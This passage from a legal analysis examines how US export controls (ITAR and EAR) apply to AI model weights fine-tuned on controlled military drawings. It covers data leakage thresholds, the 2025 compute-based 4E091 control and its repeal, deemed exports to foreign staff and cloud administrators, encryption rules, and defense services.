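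That reasoning helps people who offer a model over the internet more than people who hand over the file. The same essay accepts in a footnote that access to the weights is probably a release of technology. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2023) also records a limit on the object-code exclusion, with Commerce clarifying that its rule on passing someone a password or decryption key covers both source code and object code. State rejected the exclusion altogether in 2016 because it considered the software still on the Munitions List too sensitive.

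For hardware, the agencies distinguish having an object from learning about it. The Department of State allows a foreign person in the United States to possess a defense article without authorization, unless possession or later inspection reveals technical data to that person. The contractor could let the Dutch engineer carry a finished radar part across the workshop, but if the engineer then took it apart and learned how it was made, State could treat that as an export. The comparison is less useful once the part leaves the country, because the part itself is on the Munitions List and State never has to decide whether the metal "stores" a drawing.

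Encryption is the best comparison because it is the only case in which State has specified how hard recovery must be. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, a company may send unclassified technical data abroad without a license if it encrypts the data end to end, using encryption that meets a federal standard or provides at least 128 bits of security. The data may not go to embargoed countries, and no third party may have the means of decryption. The Bureau of Industry and Security has similar rules for technology and software.

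An encrypted drawing is still technical data, but the State Department does not treat moving it as an export while it stays unreadable. Fine-tuned weights cannot meet the conditions for this treatment because no secret key protects them. Anyone with the file and publicly available software can question the model in plain English.

### Potential access

In its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated that a foreign person's "theoretical or potential access to technology or software" is not a release, because such access reveals nothing. Three commenters wanted the regulation to distinguish actual from theoretical access, but BIS replied that its intent was already clear. The State Department adopted the same position three months later. The law firm Steptoe called this a notable change, since State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) had long treated theoretical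 access as an export.

The statement concerns whether someone has released information, not whether an item is controlled, so the contractor cannot conclude from it that a model which could leak a tolerance, but has not yet done so, is not controlled. Drawings in a locked cabinet are technical data even if no foreign person ever opens it. A company that ships the cabinet to Amsterdam has exported the drawings, whether or not anyone there has the key. Likewise, if the weights store technical data, sending them abroad is an export even before anyone types a question.

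The statement is more useful inside the United States. The contractor does not violate the ITAR merely because the Dutch engineer could in theory extract a drawing from a system the engineer can reach. But State added that a release occurs once the foreign person actually gets the data, and that whoever provided the access is the exporter. If the contractor gives the engineer access to the model in June and the engineer gets a tolerance from it in September, the contractor has made an unlicensed export in September.

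Commerce assigns responsibility differently. Under the 2016 BIS rule, a person who hacks into a database causes the release, and the unwitting owner does not. The owner is liable, however, if it stored the technology knowing that someone would take it without a required license. An employee who used a specialized attack to pull drawings out of a model would resemble the hacker. The comparison is much weaker if the contractor's own tool answered the employee's ordinary question.

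### How much leakage should count

Almost any model may occasionally state a controlled fact, so a regulator that treated models as controlled because controlled data can be recovered from them would need a threshold. It could treat any leak as sufficient, set a maximum leak rate, or consider how difficult the data is to recover or how sensitive it is.

#### Any leak

Treating a model as controlled if it leaks any technical data fits the ITAR's wording best, because the definition of technical data has no minimum amount. In 2019 a commenter asked State to exempt "basic technical data", comparing it to a car owner's manual. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) reports that State refused, explaining that it would change the definition if some technical data did not warrant control.

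Lucky guesses look like leaks. Suppose holes of a certain kind usually have one of fifty common tolerances. A model that has never seen the drawing and picks among them at random will be right about 2 percent of the time, or 20,000 times in a million answers. A user learns nothing from these answers because nothing shows which ones are right. An any-leak rule would therefore need to count only what the model gives more reliably than a model not trained on the drawing would.

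#### A leak rate

A maximum rate is easy to state, but even a low rate produces many disclosures if the model is used enough. Suppose the contractor installs the radar model at a Dutch repair firm, where 200 technicians each ask 20 questions a day for 250 days a year, or a million questions in total. If one answer in 100,000 contains a controlled figure from the drawings, the firm receives about ten a year. Each technician would see one about every twenty years on average, so no individual user would notice a pattern.

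If each answer has the same independent probability *p* of leaking, the probability of at least one leak in *N* answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*:

| Leak rate | 1,000 answers | 1 million answers | 100 million answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |

A test of 1,000 answers would usually find no leaks in any of these models. To show with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million answers without a leak.

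A leak rate makes the most sense for a model that the contractor runs itself, because the contractor can limit and record the questions. It means little for a copy that someone else holds, since the holder chooses how many questions to ask. It also would not excuse the leaks that do occur, because State's position is that any actual release to a foreign person needs authorization.

#### The cost of recovery

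A threshold based on the effort needed to extract the data would resemble the encryption rule. With 128-bit security, an attacker faces about 2¹²⁸ possible keys. At a billion guesses a second, finding the right one would take about 5 × 10²¹ years on average. A model that leaks once in a million answers offers the equivalent of about 20 bits of security, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. At 100 answers a second, the first leak would take less than three hours on average. A useful fine-tuned model is unlikely to come near the encryption standard.

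A regulator could choose a lower bar, such as the cost of getting the same information another way. If a foreign firm could lawfully buy the part and measure it for $5,000, a model that produced the dimensions only after $50,000 of computing would add little. The comparison is less reassuring for military parts, which are not sold openly. The cost of using the model also has to include checking which figures are true, which may cost more than generating them.

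#### The importance of what leaks

Knowing which alloy a part uses may help a foreign manufacturer more than knowing a thousand hole sizes. This difference barely matters under the ITAR, which exclude mere attributes such as weight but otherwise treat unclassified technical data as either controlled or not. It matters under the EAR because the control list places different technology under different controls. In the aircraft switch example, a model from which someone could recover only the drawing of the shared housing would contain 9E991 technology, which is lightly controlled. If someone could also recover the military plating recipe, the model would contain 9E610 technology, and exporting it would require a license for nearly every country.

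Under the most workable test, weights would be controlled if a competent person who held them could use published methods and a modest budget to learn a controlled fact that the base model does not reliably give. The most sensitive fact that person could recover would set the level of control. The radar contractor should therefore treat its weights as technical data if direct questions about the part regularly produce the right tolerances and the base model's answers do not. No agency has adopted such a test, and a cautious contractor would ask DDTC even after a weaker result.

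### The incentive to test badly

Critics of an extraction test can point out that it rewards companies for not looking hard. A contractor that tries ten careless questions could find nothing and export the model, while a competitor that hires specialists could find a leak after a month and have to apply for a license. The result also depends on when someone tests. A new attack in 2028 may extract drawings from the same weights that resisted every attack known in 2026, and by then copies of the model may be on servers in several countries.

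The encryption rule suggests how State might treat that exporter. In 2019, State explained that if an unauthorized person decrypts the data, the encryption did not meet the rule's conditions and the original transmission was a controlled event. By analogy, a leak in 2028 would show that the company had exported technical data in 2026. The company's clean test would not be a defense to civil liability, which does not depend on intent.

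That prospect reduces the incentive to test carelessly, because a company that misses a leak through bad testing still bears the risk. A careful test could also help the company after an unauthorized release, since State has committed to weighing the circumstances and the relative culpability of everyone involved. Some incentive to test carelessly remains, because many leaks will never come to the government's attention.

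Rules based on origin or purpose avoid the testing problem but cover the wrong models. A rule based only on origin would restrict a model that had kept nothing from the drawings, while one based only on purpose would miss a general office assistant that can reproduce them. Only a rule based on recoverable content depends on whether a foreign person could obtain the information, which is what the rules on technical data exist to prevent.

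Regulators can also work with a technical standard that changes over time. State's encryption rule relies on publications from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When a commenter asked for a year to adapt to each change in NIST's standards, State refused and said new standards would apply as soon as NIST adopted them.

Extraction testing has no comparable standard. The same round of comments included a request to extend the encryption rule to tokenization, which replaces the words or pictures in a document with random stand-ins and can be reversed only with a key. State declined because neither NIST nor anyone else had published a standard from which it could set a minimum. It would probably decline for the same reason if a contractor asked today for an exemption for any model with a leak rate below one in a million. The contractor can still submit its test results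 with a commodity jurisdiction request, including the prompts, the number of answers, the date and the base model's scores, but DDTC decides how much weight to give them.

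## The 2025 control on model weights and its repeal

No agency has published a standard for extraction tests, but for almost two years the Commerce Control List contained a simple numerical test for model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced it in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with exports of advanced chips, but one new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of unpublished AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications).

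Commerce set the compute threshold to cover the generation of general-purpose models that would follow those available in January 2025. The threshold did not depend on the subject of the training data, so it could cover a model trained on novels and recipes but not one trained on missile drawings.

### Counting the operations

The entry covered "parameters", defined as any value a model learns during training, so an adapter's weights counted as parameters, as did a full set of model weights. The operation count included pre-training and any later training, including fine-tuning, but not the computing used to collect and select the training data.

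The rule illustrated the count with a single-layer model that connects *I* inputs to *O* outputs and therefore has *N* = *I* × *O* weights. Running one training example forward through the layer takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2*N* operations. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights, takes another 4*N*. Each example therefore takes 6*N* operations, and a dataset of *D* examples takes 6*ND*.

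For a language model, *D* is roughly the number of training tokens, counted once for each pass through the data. *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large AI systems, applies the formula to Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the count is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This matches the figure in Meta's paper and is a little over a third of the 4E091 threshold.

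The rule limited developers' ability to stay under the threshold by training a small model on text written by a much larger one. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single data-generating model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating the data. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the operations spent on training it counted too. Suppose a company trained a small model with 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of them on text from an unpublished model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶. The small model's count would rise to slightly more than 2 × 10²⁶, and 4E091 would cover its weights.

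This was the closest the rule came to the argument from origin, but it applied only to data that another model had generated. A controlled radar drawing added no more to the count than an uncontrolled document of the same length.

### Fine-tuning an open model

The entry did not cover published weights, because the EAR do not cover published technology. Many companies download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. Commerce wanted to avoid restricting most of them, so it also excluded closed models derived from published ones. This exclusion ended when the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent "of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but exporters had to follow the entry.

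It is unclear what the 25 percent was a share of. Note 2 refers to the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that equals the best published model of the day on widely used benchmarks. The most natural reading is therefore 25 percent of that number, regardless of how much training had gone into the model a company downloaded. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives nearly the same reading, a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. The entry also had a separate "Technical Note 2", which defined operations in general, so an exporter might have argued that the 25 percent referred to the finished model's own total.

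The choice of reading made no difference for most companies, because the higher of the two limits applied and the fixed limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations was already very large. On the natural reading, the 25 percent limit exceeded the fixed limit only when matching the best published model would take more than 10²⁶ operations. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, it knew of no open-weight model trained with that many.

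The radar contractor was nowhere near either limit. Suppose it had fine-tuned an open model with 70 billion weights on 4,000 files averaging 12,500 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in all. One pass through the files would take

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

This is about 1.2 million times smaller than the limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach the limit, the contractor would have had to make 1.2 million passes through its files or train on about 60 trillion tokens of new material. Training an adapter would have taken even fewer operations, because the training program does not calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

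Even when fine-tuning exceeded the limit, the entry covered a model only if its training used at least 10²⁶ operations in total. The table shows how these tests apply to several models, with Llama 3 405B treated as the best published model. The fighter classifier's result is based on an assumed 100 passes over a million simulated radar signals.

| Model | Operations | Covered by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
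| Fighter classifier with 50,000 weights | 3 × 10¹³ | No, about three trillion times below the line |
| Radar assistant built on an open 70-billion-weight model | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ added | No, far below the fine-tuning limit |
| Closed model built on Llama 3 405B with 5 × 10²⁵ added | 8.8 × 10²⁵ in total | No, past the fine-tuning limit but under 10²⁶ |
| Closed model built on Llama 3 405B with 7 × 10²⁵ added | 1.08 × 10²⁶ in total | Yes |
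| Closed general chatbot trained from scratch | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The same chatbot after its developer publishes the weights | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |

The two models with the clearest military purpose, at the top of the table, fall well outside 4E091. But the exclusions limited only that entry, so a fine-tuned model could still be technology under a military entry such as 9E610, or technical data under the ITAR. A contractor that sent its radar model to Amsterdam could not have defended itself by pointing out that it had used too little computing for 4E091 to apply.

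### Who could receive the weights

Exporting weights in 4E091 required a license for every country, including close allies. How Commerce would treat an application depended mainly on where the recipient was headquartered. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an archived copy of the regulatory text, lists eighteen favored foreign destinations, among them the Netherlands, Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. Commerce would presume that it should refuse applications for companies based anywhere else. The headquarters of the ultimate parent counted too, so the Dutch subsidiary of an Indian company faced the same presumption as its parent.

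Companies based in the favored destinations could usually avoid the application. A new License Exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let a developer send them controlled weights, even at a site in a third country, as long as the site was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The site had to meet detailed security standards. For example, the operator had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through any interface to the weights, to make them difficult to copy out.

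The rule waived the license requirement for deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies based in the United States or a favored destination, regardless of the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American AI company could have worked with its most advanced model weights without a license under 4E091. The radar contractor's Dutch engineer, by contrast, would need authorization to see even one ITAR drawing.

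Commerce used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad. The weights fell under the EAR if the company had produced them in a facility whose chips or servers were on specified parts of the Commerce list. A French company that trained a sufficiently large closed model in Paris on those chips would have needed to comply, even if no American worked on it. Fine-tuning the finished model on other chips would not have changed this, nor would quantizing it, which means storing the weights with less precision to save memory. The test depended on the company's computers and not on its training data, so training on American technical drawings would not have brought a foreign model under the rule.

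A separate 25 percent allowance applied to data centers abroad that Commerce had approved to receive chips without a license for each shipment. The rule barred their operators from training a 4E091 model outside the favored destinations, or for a customer based outside them, but let them fine-tune an existing 4E091 model with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. This limit depended on the particular model, so an operator could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune one that had taken 2 × 10²⁶ to train. The allowance concerned where the work could happen, and the fine-tuned weights remained in 4E091 because they came from a closed model that was already above the threshold.

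### The case for a compute threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do. Researchers disagree about whether developers should use computing to train more weights or to train on more data, but they generally agree that, for a given architecture, more computing produces a better model. Models below the threshold were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make weapons and cyberattacks considerably easier for people without specialist skills.

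The threshold was also easy for developers to apply. Developers of the largest models fix a compute budget before training starts, so they could know months ahead whether they would need a license. Extraction tests can be run only after the model exists, and their results are easier to dispute than a company's records of its chips and training runs. The threshold was also high enough that almost no one could reach it by accident, which spared universities and small businesses the cost of legal advice.

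A strict line is also attractive because someone who steals the weights has the model permanently, can copy it anywhere, and can remove the developer's safeguards more easily than someone who only sends it questions. Commerce argued that even one diversion to a terrorist organization could be extremely serious, so it preferred to examine exports of every model above the line.

### The case against it

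Commerce's introduction to the rule describes how a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for making weapons. Such a model would be dangerous mainly because of its training data. A developer could build a specialized one with far fewer operations than the 10²⁶ threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered it.

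A fixed computing threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because the same amount of computing then produces a more capable model. Commerce acknowledged that closed-model developers had already gained more capability from the same resources through methods they kept secret. To keep the threshold current, it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would rise as open models improved.

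But Commerce also provided that this number should not fall when methods became more efficient, so that exporters could rely on it. Suppose matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a developer then finds a method that does it with 10²⁶. The official figure stays at 3 × 10²⁶. The developer can use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model considerably better than any open model and still be exempt.

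The exclusion for published weights let a developer post a model far above the threshold on a public website without a license under 4E091, even though sending the same weights to one customer in Poland required a license that Commerce would presume it should refuse. The Polish customer and everyone else could then download the weights. Commerce excluded published weights because the most capable open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and because small companies and safety researchers benefited from open models. It said this balance held "for now". That reasoning supports not controlling the open models of 2025, but it is a weak basis for a permanent exclusion that depended on publication and had no upper limit.

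The control would also have been awkward to enforce, because a weights file does not record the number of operations used to train the model. An official who found a file on a foreign server could only estimate the number from the file's size and the developer's statements. The count also ignored the computing a model uses while answering, even though a system that spends longer on a problem can often do better without further training.

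These objections are strongest against compute as the only test. A compute threshold is a workable way to choose which general-purpose models officials should examine more closely, if the government revises it often. Commerce said it would consider better measures of capability as they appeared. The threshold is useless for the radar contractor, because the amount of compute used in fine-tuning does not show whether the model can output a tolerance.

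### Eighteen months without enforcement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the main provisions. On May 13, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* by the law firm Akin. Chip companies including Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. Commerce promised a replacement only "in the future" (Nextgov, *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*, 2025).

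A press release does not amend a regulation, so 4E091 was still on the Commerce Control List in August 2026. Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A developer could expect no penalty for exporting weights above the control's threshold without a license while the instruction to enforcement staff remained in effect. But the regulation still required a license, and Commerce could have withdrawn the instruction as quickly as it gave it.

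Commerce had tried once before to complete the repeal. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it on March 13. The government's regulatory agenda had described the project as rescinding parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and creating a more streamlined system for deploying American AI abroad. The post says the reason for the withdrawal is unclear. When Commerce restricted two Anthropic models that June, it relied on other powers.

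BIS formally ended the control with its interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the rule removed the 4E091 entry along with most of the 2025 framework. It lists two provisions that survived, a License Exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the direct product rule for advanced chips, but neither concerns weights. The direct product rule for weights applied only to items in 4E091, so it no longer covers anything.

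### What took its place

Commerce did not replace 4E091 with another control on weights. None of the changes that Morrison Foerster lists is one, and the agency's own announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention weights. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI, which is worth knowing when searching the new rules.)

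The November rule does use a compute threshold, but for access to chips. An exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of chip speed. The main category of restricted chips starts at 4,800 units each, so 2,500 chips at the bottom of that category would reach the limit. Commerce now tries to limit Chinese companies' ability to train or run large models on rented American chips, whereas 4E091 limited their access to the weights of models that others had trained.

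Two other measures partly overlap with the old entry, but neither classifies weights or requires a license to export them. When Commerce stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, it issued guidance for Americans who knowingly help to train AI models for companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, foreign companies acting against these policies risk being put on the Entity List even if they have broken no rule. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for reviewing AI models. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, it is voluntary and unpublished, and apparently leaves out open-weight models.

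The closed models that 4E091 covered therefore no longer have their own entry, and their developers must classify them under the general definitions. If the weights are technology but not technology for any listed item, they fall into EAR99. The repeal does not mean that weights in general are outside the EAR, or that they are not technology, because Commerce removed only one entry, which depended on the scale of training.

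## Deemed exports: staff, contractors and cloud providers who handle the model

Now that 4E091 is gone, the ordinary disclosure rules determine who may work on the radar model. They apply from the first day of the project, because people handle the drawings long before any weights exist.

### When showing something is an export

State Department and BIS rules both define a deemed export as "releasing or otherwise transferring" controlled information to a foreign person in the United States. A release happens when an inspection reveals the information to that person, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing.

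Temporary visitors also count as foreign persons, and BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention students, tourists and technical experts. The Dutch engineer's work visa therefore doesn't authorize access to the drawings.

The EAR and the ITAR also treat nationality differently. Under the EAR, a release to a foreign person is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The law firm WSGR gives the example of a Haitian citizen who later becomes a citizen of Canada. A release to that person is an export to Canada under the EAR, and to both Canada and Haiti under the ITAR.

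The difference can decide a case. If the contractor's engineer was born in China and gave up Chinese citizenship to become Dutch, Commerce would consider only the Dutch citizenship. State would also count China, and it applies a presumption of denial to exports there. The Commerce rule can also work against an employee, because it goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A Dutch citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Arab Emirates would count as a resident of the Emirates.

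In 2016 a commenter asked State to adopt the Commerce rule. State refused, saying that the ITAR now covered fewer, more sensitive items, which should be controlled more strictly. In 2022 it proposed to stop counting former citizenships, including renounced ones. The parallel rule for releases abroad still counts them, according to a February 2026 copy on CustomsMobile.

### Collecting and labeling the drawings

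Suppose a Dutch IT specialist writes the script that copies 4,000 files out of the "Radar engineering" folder. When the script runs, the specialist sees only file names and sizes, which don't show how to make the part. If the specialist then opens three drawings to check that the copy worked, the contractor has made three releases. Under State's rule, the contractor is the exporter because it provided the access.

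Labeling is the clearest case. Labelers read drawings and write questions and answers about them to create training examples, so every foreign labeler who opens a controlled drawing receives technical data.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, sending technical data to a US person in the United States is not an export, and a company organized under US law normally counts as a US person. The contractor may therefore send its drawings to an American labeling company. If that company assigns the drawings to an Indian citizen in its Ohio office, the assignment is a deemed export. If it uploads them to its office in Manila, the export happens before anyone there opens them.

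A foreign labeling firm needs State Department approval, and may need further authorization to share the data with some of its employees. The 2016 rule lets an approved foreign company share unclassified technical data with regular employees of other nationalities if they are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. They must also be in one of those countries or the United States, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement unless an approved agreement already covers their employer. At an approved Polish firm, a Spanish labeler in Warsaw would qualify. A colleague with Spanish and Argentine citizenship would not, and the firm would need another exemption or an approval for that person. Passing half the drawings to a second Polish company would also require approval, even if that company had to return them.

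An old approval may not cover AI training. State Department licenses authorize only the items, parties and end uses described in the application. Suppose a Polish repair shop holds the radar drawings under a license for maintaining the radar and decides to fine-tune a model on them. Under the ITAR, a change of end use within one country is a "retransfer" and requires approval. The shop could argue that a repair assistant is another way of doing licensed repairs. That argument is reasonable if the shop keeps the model for its own technicians, but weak if it sells the model to others.

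### Training and debugging

The Dutch engineer could start a training run and watch the error fall from 2.1 to 0.4, because that work reveals no technical data.

Ordinary troubleshooting makes it harder to keep the drawings out of sight, because it puts their text on the engineer's screen. Many training scripts print a few examples at the start so that the engineer can check the formatting. When a run crashes, the error message may include the record that caused it. An engineer who wants to know why the model learns slowly will look at the examples with the highest error. Storing the text as tokens doesn't protect it, because a public table converts the tokens back into words.

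Calls and shared screens can also be deemed exports. Friling Law's list of possible deemed exports includes debugging sessions that involve controlled code, access to code repositories, and video calls about system design. The contractor can reduce the risk by having the Dutch engineer debug with invented drawings in the same format while a US colleague runs the real job.

Even US staff can export technical data by opening it abroad. If an American engineer in an Amsterdam hotel opens a drawing stored in Ohio, the State Department considers this an export because a copy reaches the Netherlands, however briefly. An exemption covers US persons who do this for their own use, as long as they keep the data secure and let no unauthorized person see it.

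### Evaluation and checkpoints

To evaluate the model, the contractor compares its answers to test questions with reference answers taken from the drawings. A foreign evaluator who sees the reference answers has received technical data, regardless of the model's output, but one who sees only the model's score of 82 percent has not.

An evaluator who reads the model's replies without the reference answers is an intermediate case. Showing the evaluator a correct tolerance may be a release, even though the evaluator may be unable to tell it from an invented one. A results sheet that marks each reply "correct" or "incorrect" lets the evaluator tell them apart, so the contractor should restrict the marked replies as strictly as the reference answers.

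The training program also saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a failed run can resume. Checkpoint folders often also contain logs and sample outputs, which may contain exact text from the drawings. Cloud storage services can automatically copy files to another region. If the weights are technical data and a copy goes to Ireland, the contractor has exported them.

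### What the encryption rules cover

Encryption can solve the Irish storage problem. The end-to-end encryption rules described earlier cover remote storage, because the sender and the intended recipient may be the same. The ITAR also require any other recipient to be a US person in the United States or someone authorized to receive the data.

The location limit in BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* covers data intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo. The ITAR limit also covers data sent to a person in such a country or sent from there.

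Neither rule lets a third party have the means of decryption. Many cloud services encrypt stored files by default but keep the keys, so the provider can decrypt the files. This protects the files if a disk is stolen but does not meet either rule. *Export Controls in The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, recommends that companies host their own keys, among other measures.

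Training falls outside the encryption rules because the training program has to decrypt the drawings in the server's memory before using them. If the server is in the United States and a US company runs it, the contractor does not need those rules, since sending the drawings there is not an export. If the server is in Frankfurt, the drawings are decrypted in Germany, so the rules do not cover the transfer.

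Under the ITAR, using a key or password to "cause technical data outside of the United States to be in unencrypted form" is itself a release, even if no foreign person is present. A US engineer in Ohio who unlocks the drawings on the Frankfurt server has therefore made a release, and the contractor needs a license or an exemption even if the server's operators never view them. The EAR's definition of release has no such clause and requires that the information reach a foreign person. Sending readable technology to Germany is still an export under the EAR, but Commerce requires a license only if the technology's classification calls for one.

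### Administrators who could look but do not

Even in an American data center, some of the provider's administrators may be foreign persons technically able to read a customer's memory or disks. Both agencies say that this potential access is not a release, so the contractor has made no export unless one of them actually views a drawing.

Keys and passwords are controlled more strictly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines "access information" as information that lets someone read encrypted technical data, such as decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Under the ITAR, a company needs authorization to give a foreign person this information if it "can cause or enable" access to the data. The Commerce rule applies only if the company knows that sharing the information would result in an unauthorized release.

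If the contractor encrypts its drawings and gives a Dutch administrator the key for emergencies, the ITAR requires approval before the handover, even if the administrator never uses the key. The EAR probably does not require approval if the contractor has good reason to believe the administrator will never open the files.

Under a literal reading of the ITAR, a Dutch administrator with full control of a server of unencrypted drawings has only potential access to them, while one who holds the key to encrypted drawings has needed approval from the start. This is odd, but a contractor would be foolish to leave its drawings unencrypted because of it. The contractor is still responsible if the administrator looks at the drawings, and it has made looking easier. It is more sensible to encrypt them and give keys only to US persons.

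Confidential computing goes further by using processors that keep a program's memory encrypted and decrypt it only inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. The chip can also produce a signed record of the software it is running. The contractor checks this record before its system sends the key, which helps ensure that the provider has not substituted a program that leaks the drawings.

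Confidential computing is a strong safeguard in the United States because it removes most of the administrators' potential access, but it achieves less abroad. The contractor could argue that a protected chip in Frankfurt is its own "security boundary", a term in both encryption rules, so the drawings stay encrypted until they reach it. But the chip then decrypts them in Germany, which the ITAR's clause on unencrypted data covers. The argument is stronger for Commerce-controlled drawings, since no person in Germany ever sees them in readable form. Neither rule mentions confidential computing, so a contractor that relies on it abroad should ask the relevant agency first.

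### Handling weights without reading a drawing

Suppose the Dutch engineer's job is to move checkpoints between servers, check them for corruption and merge the finished adapter into the base model. The engineer never opens a drawing or queries the model. Whether this is an export depends on whether the weights themselves count as controlled technical data.

If the weights are ITAR software, they are themselves technical data, so the engineer handles technical data every day without understanding any of it. Giving the engineer a copy would fit the phrase "otherwise transferring" and would need approval.

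The result is less clear if the weights are a container, controlled only because they store facts from the drawings. The engineer learns none of those facts by moving the file, just as they would learn nothing by carrying a sealed box of drawings. Asking the model for a tolerance would be like opening the box. On this view, the engineer could maintain the file on the contractor's servers without a release but should not receive a personal copy, which they could query at home without anyone knowing.

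Under the EAR, if the weights count as technology, their classification determines whether releasing them to the engineer requires a license. Releasing weights equivalent to 9E610 technology to a Dutch engineer would require a license or License Exception, while releasing EAR99 weights generally would not.

The argument from origin is the strictest, since it would treat the weights like the drawings even if the weights retained nothing from them. It would bar the engineer from moving a file from which no one could learn anything about radar. This is a further reason to doubt the argument, because the deemed-export rules concern what a foreign person learns or receives.

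Commerce's June 2026 directive to Anthropic shows how disruptive a control on staff can be. According to Mayer Brown, its license requirement for the Mythos and Fable models covered even the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that a second letter, two weeks later, lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. That letter did not address Fable 5. By July, S&P Global (2026) was describing the controls as temporary.

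The radar contractor, like any company, may have to shut off a model that the government restricts if it does not know which employees can access that model.

### Helping a foreign client fine-tune

A company can also need approval without sharing technical data, because the ITAR regulate defense services. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense service* defines these to include furnishing assistance, including training, to foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, in the design, development, production, testing, repair or use of defense articles. The definition lists furnishing technical data separately, so assistance alone can be a defense service.

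Suppose an American machine-learning consultancy helps a Dutch company fine-tune a model on the company's own drawings of a military radar. The consultants bring only public software and their experience. They choose the learning rate, clean the examples and correct errors in the answers, and no American technical data leaves the United States.

There is a strong case that this is a defense service if the finished model is itself a defense article, for example because it is software directly related to the radar. The consultants have then assisted in developing a defense article, which the definition covers. Even if the model is not controlled, they may have assisted in repairing the radar by building a tool for that purpose. The definition does not depend on who designed the radar, where the drawings came from or whether the consultants' methods are public. Friling Law advises that consulting,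 optimization or integration help may qualify without any data transfer.

The assistance also has to be in work on a defense article. Teaching a tank manufacturer's accountants to use a spreadsheet does not meet this requirement. A general fine-tuning course that uses recipes and novels as examples is closer to the spreadsheet lesson, even if every student works for an arms company. But once the consultants investigate why the model gets a radar tolerance wrong, they are working on the radar's maintenance. The practical test is whether the help depends on the military item or would be the same for any client.

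The State Department (2024) proposed revising the definition after a review that looked for, among other things, controlled activities whose wording needed clarification. The old definition was still in force as of June 2026.

For a defense service, the usual approval is a technical assistance agreement, a contract between the American and foreign parties that DDTC approves in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions for training and military service* waives the agreement for training in the basic operation and maintenance of equipment lawfully exported to the same recipient. If the contractor sold the radar to the Dutch navy under a license, it could teach sailors to switch it on and clean it. The exemption excludes training in intermediate and depot-level repairs, the more complex work done away from the ship, so the contractor could not rely on it to help the navy fine-tune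 a model for those repairs.

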